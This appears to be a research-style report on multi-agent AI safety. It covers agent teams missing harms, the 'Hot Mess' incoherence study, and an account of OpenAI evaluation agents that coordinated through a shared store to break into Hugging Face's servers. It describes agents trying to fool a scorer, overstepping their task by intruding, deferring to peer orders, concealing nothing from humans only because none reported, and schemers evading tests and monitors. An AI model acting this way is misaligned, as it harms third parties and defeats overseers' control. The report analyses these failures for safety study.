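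Across the five models, an agent discovered harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs on sepsis and 7% on the recommender. With Mythos Preview, no ordinary team discovered harm on the recommender. The rate may be lower on the recommender partly because those teams had less harm to find. Their average safety score was fairly high, at 0.75.

The coders' behaviour is understandable, since developers train models to follow instructions closely and a coder that rewrites other coders' modules can also cause damage. But no coder's module covered the safety of the whole program.

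Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. They calculated the average advantage of a single agent over a team, controlling for differences between models. They then recalculated it, also controlling for whether an agent in each run had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. If teams score lower because they do these things less often, most of the advantage should disappear in the second calculation.

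On sepsis, the single agent's advantage was 0.241, or about 24 percentage points. It fell to 0.184 after allowing for testing, 0.168 after discovery and 0.039 after attempted fixes. The three behaviours together therefore account for

(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

of the gap. The largest drop comes with the fixes, but an agent can fix only what it has found, so the figures don't show that discovery mattered less than action.

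On the recommender, the advantage fell only from 0.124 to 0.104, a 16% drop that was not statistically significant. Something else must explain most of the difference, possibly the choice of design. In Shen and colleagues' runs with Opus 4.1, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone. A team that starts with a riskier design can end up with a worse program even if its agents test as often as a single agent would.

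Even the 84% does not prove cause. The experimenters randomly assigned the arrangement of agents, but not whether the agents tested or fixed anything. After the analysis adjusted for testing and fixing, runs in which an agent found harm also had lower safety scores, probably because a bad program gives agents more harm to find. If so, the agents' behaviour partly reflects the quality of the program as well as affecting it.

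### Reviewers, chats and a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to bring teams up to the level of a single agent. In one, all nine agents could use a group chat, where the manager explained who was doing what. In another, each coder needed approval from a reviewer, which was a separate agent, another coder or the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the complete system. None of these worked reliably, although the chat helped somewhat on sepsis with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

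A *designated safety lead* did better on sepsis. The manager makes one coder responsible for ensuring that the whole program meets the safety goal and lets that coder change any file. In a separate remedy, the manager writes a safety specification before dividing the work and gives every coder a copy. The table shows the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across all five models.

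| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. The two seem to work differently. Testing, discovery and fixing explain 76% of the lead's effect on the sepsis task but only 6% of the specification's. The specification didn't make agents test the program more often, so it probably made each coder more cautious within its own module.

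On the recommender, the lead alone made almost no difference. This fits the mediation analysis, since a remedy for diffusion of responsibility can't help much where diffusion explains little of the gap. Both remedies together recovered about two-thirds of the gap, but Opus 4.6 teams with both were still 8 points below the single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a similar remedy on the consulting tasks by giving the team an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a written specification raised it further.

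These results support the third meaning of unified control, in which one part is responsible for the whole result. In the most telling comparison, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to fix any problem. On sepsis this did not close the gap, even though the coders had much the same instructions as a safety lead. The main difference was that eight agents had the responsibility instead of one. Safety was also the lead's assignment, whereas the other coders had it in addition to a module.

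But naming a responsible agent is not enough. In another version, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do. This also failed, perhaps because the manager relied on a coder to notice the harm first and couldn't edit the code itself. The safety lead, by contrast, had to examine the whole program and could fix the problems it found.

The evidence for the other two meanings is weaker. The teams with a safety lead still had eight coders, so a single writer was not necessary. Shared information helped somewhat, as the gains from the chat and the specification show, but the agents already had access to all the code in the shared folder, and that access didn't make any particular agent responsible for testing the finished program.

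How much authority a lead needs probably depends on the work. In Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget test, where each agent served a different user, some leads controlled all the jobs and others could only give advice. When told to rank the jobs by value, both kinds beat a single coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of sixteen. Advice was enough in the smaller teams because the other agents could carry it out. A safety lead, however, has to find faults its colleagues missed, and it may miss them too if it runs the same model.

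### The single agent as a standard

Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it can see the whole task. That is reasonable for measuring what teamwork changes, but the single agent was not always safe. By the same arithmetic as before, single agents running Mythos Preview caught at most 75% of sepsis cases on average. The best-organised teams did about 25 points better, so they did more than restore the single agent's behaviour. To allow for this, Srinivasan and colleagues also test a single agent given two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. They count a remedy as successful if the team's score falls between the scores of the two kinds of single agent.

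The safety score also doesn't measure unnecessary treatment. A program that treats everyone catches every case, but it costs four times the limit and doesn't help doctors choose whom to treat. In Shen and colleagues' sepsis runs with Opus 4.5, 45 of 50 single agents used a simple prompt that generally led to treating all patients. The teams more often tried to select patients, which saved money but missed some cases. Some of the single agent's advantage on this task may therefore come from skipping the difficult part, which is choosing whom to treat. In the later study, 31% of sepsis runs had a perfect safety score, but that figure doesn't distinguish accurate programs from those that treated everyone.

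The goals conflict by design, and the conflict is even more severe on the recommender than on sepsis, because an agent can't reach either goal even if it ignores the other. The test collection contains only 45 true articles, so a full list of 50 must include at least five false ones, or 10%, which is twice the permitted share. Ranking the articles purely by views gives about 4.3 million views, below the target of 5 million.

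A human developer with such a brief would probably go back to the client. This earns no credit in the experiments, since the scores depend on the finished program. An agent that merely works out that the goals are incompatible doesn't count as having discovered harm. The gaps come from tasks where the team has to sacrifice one of its goals, and they may be smaller in ordinary projects where it can meet both.

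### Beyond Claude

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. All four researchers had also worked on the earlier study, and the two software tasks use the same data, so the second study is not an independent replication of the first. Shen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and found little or no gap in most scenarios. This is only mildly reassuring, because with GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low on ethics. Teams running GPT-5-mini often failed to send or format their emails correctly, so their results are a poor test of teamwork.

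In other experiments, the effect of a team varied by model family, but Claude did not always do worse. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that delegating harmful requests to a second agent made four of six models more likely to carry them out in full, but made Claude and Kimi less likely to do so. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models a wrong answer and told them that other, made-up AI systems had agreed on it. With two made-up systems, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of general-assistant questions fell from 100% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accepted the group's answer on some tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

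Resisting a wrong answer is different from taking on a problem that nobody has been assigned. Claude teams often left such problems alone, as do other models. In Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget test, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

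## Consistent failure and inconsistent failure: the Hot Mess study

The remedies described so far aim to make a system's actions fit together. That makes the system safer only if those actions serve what the user wants. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI models more often fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They concluded that failures on long tasks are mostly of the second kind. Critics objected strongly, and much of the dispute is about what "incoherence" means.

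### Bias and variance

Suppose a system does the same task many times. Let *x* be its output on one run, *t* the correct output and *m* its average output over all runs. If E stands for the average over runs, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

E[(*x* − *t*)²] = (*m* − *t*)² + E[(*x* − *m*)²].

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far off the system is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the runs differ from one another. The study's measure, which its revised version calls error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

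error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The table works this out for three systems when the correct output is 0.

| Outputs | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 or −1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The first two systems have the same total error, but they may not do the same harm. If each output is the dollar error on an invoice, 100 invoices from the first system leave the accounts wrong by $200. The second system's errors largely cancel, so the accounts are typically wrong by about $20 (2 × √100). But if a $2 error makes an invoice invalid, both systems produce 100 invalid invoices.

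### The survey behind the idea

The idea comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the study. Many arguments about AI risk assume that a very intelligent system would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this, because people are intelligent and still undermine their own plans.

He asked 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to help test the assumption. Four of them listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five raters then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the raters judged the more intelligent ones less coherent.

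The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so it is unclear what the coherence ranking measures. The coherence question asked both whether an entity pursues a single goal and whether it undermines itself. A large company with many unrelated products might pursue many goals without undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey as a pilot, and he also notes that a more intelligent creature's actions may seem incoherent because people don't understand them.

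Even if the ranking is right, it is not very reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the entity applies coherently. With invented numbers, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% scores 30, so the less coherent system is more powerful. Jakub similarly argues in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that a system's influence on its environment matters more than its coherence. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, restated its argument with the premise it seems to need, that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That premise is hard to accept because the raters judged smarter creatures less coherent, yet people harm less intelligent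 animals all the time.

### Longer runs, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues used repeated runs instead of raters' opinions. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all far behind the leading models of late 2026. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software in SWE-bench Verified, and answered questions about their own attitudes to safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. For the knowledge questions, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation comes from the prompt rather than random sampling.

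On every kind of task, the model's errors became more incoherent as it reasoned longer or took more actions. In one extreme case, when asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation, since models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts were much less consistent in their errors. Difficulty is thus unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model may reason for longer on the attempts where it is undecided. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that seem plausible only after a long argument.

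*The Hot Mess of AI* offers a possible mechanism: variance accumulates over a long run unless something corrects it. Accumulation alone doesn't predict the result, however. If every step adds independent noise with variance *v* and also a constant error *b* in the same direction, then after *n* steps

variance = *nv*  and  squared bias = *n*²*b*².

The bias grows faster, so error-incoherence would fall as the run got longer. For it to rise, the steady errors must be very small or not accumulate. The study did not investigate why either would be the case.

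Raising a model's reasoning budget, a setting developers can change, had a different effect from the model reasoning for longer unprompted. It improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that a larger budget gives the model more room to find and correct mistakes.

### The dispute about larger models

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used spent reasoning about them. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on the easier groups, but less consistent errors on the hardest group, because bias fell faster than variance there as the models grew. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the general-knowledge questions, but the Llama 3 models did not.

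A small artificial experiment showed a clearer trend. The researchers trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably.

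RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, disputes that reading in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that the small networks get stuck before they reach the lowest point, so their bias comes from a lack of ability and not from a different goal. The setup also differs from the main experiments in that the networks always chose the most likely next token, so the variance comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same task.

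RobertM also objects to the abstract's claim that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". By his count, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings show a clear positive relationship. But those two are the 2023 survey and the artificial experiment, and the third, the only one that measures existing language models, gave mixed results. The result on length is much better supported than any general claim about size.

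The study also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Systems that reliably optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so a model is unlikely to become one unless developers work hard to make it one. RobertM quotes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5 that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, which language models do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says the point is that developers have to work for every such property. But AI companies are already working hard to make agents pursue long tasks to the end, so the argument is little help in predicting how future agents will behave.

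### A ratio without a quantity

RobertM mainly objects to the measure itself. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1, even though it is rarely wrong. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0.

The coding results show how far this goes. The researchers scored each unit test, a small automatic check of part of a program, as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent passes a test in a share *p* of its runs, the total error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so for that test

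error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

For a single test, the measure is the pass rate. An agent that passes 29 of 30 runs scores 0.97, and one that passes 3 of 30 scores 0.1. Over many tests, the measure is the chance that another run would pass a test the agent has just failed. That is useful for deciding whether to try again, but it would be odd to call the agent that passes 29 runs more incoherent than the one that passes 3.

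Hägele and colleagues say they chose a ratio to separate the type of error from its frequency. This is a fair defence as long as readers don't treat the ratio as a measure of danger. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 runs has a higher error-incoherence than one that does so in half its runs, but it is far safer.

Sohl-Dickstein goes further and calls low bias with high variance "a much better position to be in". Any unwanted goal would then differ between copies of the model and over time, so the copies would be less likely to work towards it together. The difference between copies follows from the measure, if the tests are representative. The change over time is less certain, because the study compares the results of separate runs and doesn't track whether a model keeps to one goal within a run. A single run with the wrong goal can also do serious damage.

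Deception is a harder problem for the study. RobertM complains that the setup ignores "deceptive schemers", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is right if the tests include a situation in which the schemer acts on its goal. But if it behaves well whenever it might be under test, the tests would measure only its honest mistakes. Those could well be inconsistent, which would make the schemer look like a harmless hot mess.

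The measure also combines failures with different causes. An agent may forget an instruction, fail to look for a fact it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. In the rebuilt inbox incident, the agent broke the user's rule in 30 of 100 sessions. If those sessions count as repeated runs, the error-incoherence is 0.7, which suggests a largely unpredictable agent. But most of the apparent randomness came from the loss of the rule in compaction, a single fault that a developer can fix. This cause could not have been identified from the final results alone.

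### Between runs and within a run

The inbox example also shows how error-incoherence differs from incoherent action. The study measures error-incoherence across separate runs of one model, whereas incoherent action occurs between parts of one system during a single run.

Contradiction within a run and variation between runs can each occur without the other. In the travel example, every run ends with the same contradictory bookings, so the error-incoherence is 0. An assistant that books a different wrong hotel on each run has a high error-incoherence, even if its flights and hotels always match. The two sometimes share a cause. For example, a summary that loses a rule on some runs but not others causes both. But the study doesn't show how often the parts of an agent work against each other, or whether long tasks make that more common.

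In a reply to RobertM's post, one of the researchers largely accepted this criticism of the wording and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The researcher added that they had not studied whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for the accompanying blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, and revised it.

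### Consistency without alignment

The most direct way to make a system more consistent is to run it several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on graduate-level science questions, collecting 320 answers to each and averaging them in groups of up to 32. For a group of *k* independent runs,

total error = bias² + variance / *k*.

The results matched the formula. Variance fell in proportion to 1/*k*, and bias did not change. If a system starts with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, averaging 32 runs reduces its total error from 4 to about 1.09. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from bias, which is the same in every run.

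Voting makes a system more consistent, but it can also make a mistake more common if the agent already makes that mistake on most runs. Suppose an agent misreads a request in the same way on 60% of runs, and the system does whatever most runs recommend. With 25 independent runs, the system acts on the misreading about 85% of the time. If the agent misread the request on only 40% of runs, voting would reduce the failures to about 15%.

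Agents also can't average over repeated attempts at most actions because, as *The Hot Mess of AI* points out, the state of the world usually can't be reset. A system can still compare several proposed actions before it carries one out.

The closest later test used somewhat newer models but did not repeat the study's measurement. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each answer 200 questions ten times. The agents had to search for facts in several documents and combine them. Mehta calls a failure "consistent-wrong" if the agent took at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs and most of its answers were wrong. These failures made up 61% of the errors for Claude, the most accurate of the four models, and 25% for Llama.

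A majority vote of three runs therefore added only 0.1 to 2 percentage points to accuracy. Having the agent answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. With three of the models, this raised accuracy to 87–88% but left about 40–45% of the questions unanswered. With Gemini, accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%. Agreement between runs is useful evidence that an answer is right, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

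Mehta found that about 30% of those consistent mistakes on the hardest questions were correct answers in a different wording, which the automatic scoring had rejected. The agents also took only four or five steps on average, so the results don't contradict the finding that longer runs are less consistent. But *Consistency Amplifies* (Mehta, 2026) reports a similar pattern in software tasks, where 71% of Claude's failures came from making the same wrong assumption in every run.

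Agents are also still inconsistent. Princeton's *Key Findings* on agent reliability reports a large gap, for every model it covers, between solving a task at least once in several attempts and solving it every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (0.8⁵).

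The main safety advantage of consistency is that it makes faults easier to find. A fault that occurs on every run appears the first time someone tests for it. If a fault occurs on 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Consistency helps only if the test includes the situation that triggers the fault and the tester recognises the result as wrong. A travel assistant that always books the hotel with the highest commission would pass any test that checks only whether bookings match across runs.

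In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, a consistent kind of failure in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training scores success. They think this kind of error played little part in their tests because the goals were clear. Where developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds, so that the model reliably does the wrong thing.

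Unified control can stop the parts of a system from contradicting one another, much as averaging stops runs from differing, but neither corrects a mistake that all the parts or all the runs share.

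## Coordinated failure: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together on a shared mistake and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, and no person had told any of them to attack another company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

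*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the fuller accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI summarises the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

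### A request for help

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which probably have no solution. From 7 July, OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

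On 8 July, an agent with an apparently impossible task noticed other agents using the same store of software packages and left a note there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved.

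The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted their strings and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked.

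On 10 July, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and posted them on the board. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

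### Safeguards and warnings

OpenAI's statement of 21 July, quoted by Cyber Daily, said the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation". They were less likely than the company's public products to refuse a hacking task, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions and software checks that customers' agents run with. When it restored its standard instructions and harness in a later test, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold.

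OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is for the system as of late August, after the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour.

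People had noticed warning signs too. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents first exploited a flaw in the package store on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents using the store to communicate, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the store broke down under the agents' traffic a week later, the leaders handling the outage didn't understand what the messages meant. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and let the evaluations resume. As with the cancelled trip to Lisbon, one part of the organisation knew something that another part needed to know.

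### Permission from peers

OpenAI had not appointed an orchestrator for these agents, but some took on the role themselves. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It could direct them only because they were willing to accept its assignments. Other agents took over coordinating the attack itself.

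Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it was, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. A different agent, which had no right to approve the attack either, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

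Some agents also sacrificed their own chances of success for the group. The board's coordinators recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the run of whichever agent carried them out. One volunteer tried to delay, but gave in after another agent pressed it to honour its commitment. The volunteer's reasoning included the line "We should obey collective." These agents generally believed that they had already spoiled their own scores, so they were giving up less than it might seem, but their behaviour is still hard to explain as each agent pursuing its own task.

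Deference could also restrain the agents. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. A few agents refused to join the attack, but no agent told a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so, and one of those decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. The safety teams described earlier left problems alone for much the same reason.

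Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the height of the attack took part in the attack. This figure does not measure how often an ordinary agent would follow its peers. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the messages may mostly have justified what it was already inclined to do.

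The agents' stated motives also suggest that deference was only part of the cause. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified interest in the scorer as a motive in 97, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and an agent may not write down everything that influences it. Still, most of these agents seem to have joined because they had the same problem and the same false belief about how to solve it. Deference helped them set aside their doubts about the method.

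The group was not well organised, either. Agents complained that others ignored requests to pause, and one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent later acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

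### Training as subagents

OpenAI trains its leading models to start a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them through an official tool. The company believes this habit spread to tasks without the tool. Typically, an agent would leave a note in shared storage as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. On 12 May, for example, an agent in training left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed for its task. Training then reinforced such exchanges. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

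This explains why the agents communicated, but not why they followed one another's instructions. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI also considers subagent training an important cause of their deference. This is plausible, because a subagent gets its instructions from another agent and does well in training if it carries them out. A model trained this way may treat an assignment from an unfamiliar agent on a message board as a legitimate order. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from an OpenAI researcher, but testing it was outside the scope of their investigation. A direct test would be to compare the model with one trained in the same way but without subagents.

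The cause affects how widely the problem will spread. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs. If both companies' models learned to do this from subagent training, developers can change the training. Anderson would find it more worrying if the models had learned that recruiting other agents is generally a good way to get things done.

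Developers are unlikely to give up subagent training altogether, because parallel work saves time. In August 2025, Epoch AI forecast that models trained to start and coordinate other agents would replace systems in which people write out each agent's role. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which would keep the benefits of subagents if the agents learn to tell which sources are authorised. But such training can make agents too hostile. Anderson describes Claude starting to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business. Anthropic attributed this partly to training Claude to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, when Anthropic omitted the training responsible.

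### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Adding reviewers is a common way to catch mistakes, and how well it works depends on whether the reviewers fail separately. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of the time. If they are identical, they all miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. This is correlated failure in its simplest form.

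Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, they behave as one reviewer on a share *c* of faults and independently on the rest, so that with a miss rate of *p* all three miss a fault with probability

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*³.

With *c* = 20% and *p* = 10%, the rate is about 2.1%, more than twenty times the independent figure. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because their shared blind spots keep the rate from falling below *cp*, or 2%.

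In the Hugging Face case, each agent that read the board could have questioned the belief about the scorer. The belief looked well supported because hundreds of agents agreed on it, but many of them used the same model and had read the same paper or one another's messages about it. Successes also spread through the board as efficiently as errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way into a system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. On average, about one agent gets in if they are isolated, but the rest can follow if they share what they find.

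Anthropic has shown that copies of a model can behave alike even without orders or peer pressure. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time and had to name their branches, the separate lines of work in a code repository, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

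A duplicate title is harmless, but the same tendency can bring down a shared system. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. Asking more often is a sensible tactic for a single agent, but it fails when every agent does it.

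Agents can even coordinate without talking. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more because their contexts and models will differ. That is reasonable, but a test suite, an office or a software project can easily contain many copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for shared resources. It adds that the result depends on the agents' motives, as the message board at OpenAI showed.

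### The orchestrator as a single point of failure

An orchestrator might not have prevented the intrusion. If one agent had been responsible for all the others, OpenAI could have stopped them all by stopping that agent, instead of hunting through separate runs. But if that agent had held the same false belief, it could have directed every agent towards Hugging Face from the start.

If ten workers each spoil their own part of a job 5% of the time, independently, an average of half a part goes wrong per job, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the workers are perfect but the orchestrator misreads the request 5% of the time and gives every worker a wrong assignment, the average is still half a part per job, but all ten parts fail in one job out of 20. An average error rate would not distinguish the two systems, though the second is far more likely to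 fail completely. An orchestrator can also catch its workers' mistakes, as the comparison of layouts showed, but the workers are not in a position to catch the orchestrator's.

The workers can't easily object, because none of them sees the whole plan. The hacking group GTG-1002 took advantage of this in 2025. Anderson recounts that the group had Claude divide a spying campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then passed them to other Claude agents, which carried them out. Those agents might well have refused if they had seen the complete plan. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails against such attacks.

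An attacker who takes over an honest orchestrator gets the same advantage, along with workers that have learned to follow the orchestrator. Workers could notice a bad assignment if each of them received the user's original request, but only if the orchestrator couldn't alter the request on the way. The same goes for checks on the result. A program that compares all the assignments with the request and can't be switched off by the orchestrator offers more protection than a second agent that receives only the orchestrator's version.

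### Many limited systems or one

Eric Drexler made the best-known case against a single controller in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before today's agents existed. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, resources and time, rather than one agent with broad goals. People would decide how to combine the services, and some services would check others. He argued that developers could keep the checkers from colluding by making them different from each other and restricting their communication.

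Each of the agents at OpenAI had one task, a fixed budget and its own sandbox, yet they worked as a group on something nobody had requested. The case is better evidence that such limits are hard to enforce than that they are useless, because the arrangement met few of Drexler's conditions. Nearly all the agents involved ran the same model, they could reach a shared store, and the notes on it outlasted the agents that wrote them. The agent that opened the board passed its research on to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, so the limit on its own time did little to limit the project.

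*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, starts from the opposite worry, that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. Tests of single models would then miss the most capable system in existence. The paper proposes that agents deal with each other inside controlled markets, with verified identities, reputations, records that people can audit, and barriers between the market and the outside world. Verified identities would have made it harder for an agent at OpenAI to pass as another or to issue a "GO" that looked official. But these agents built their own channels, and the proposal governs only channels that its designers know about.

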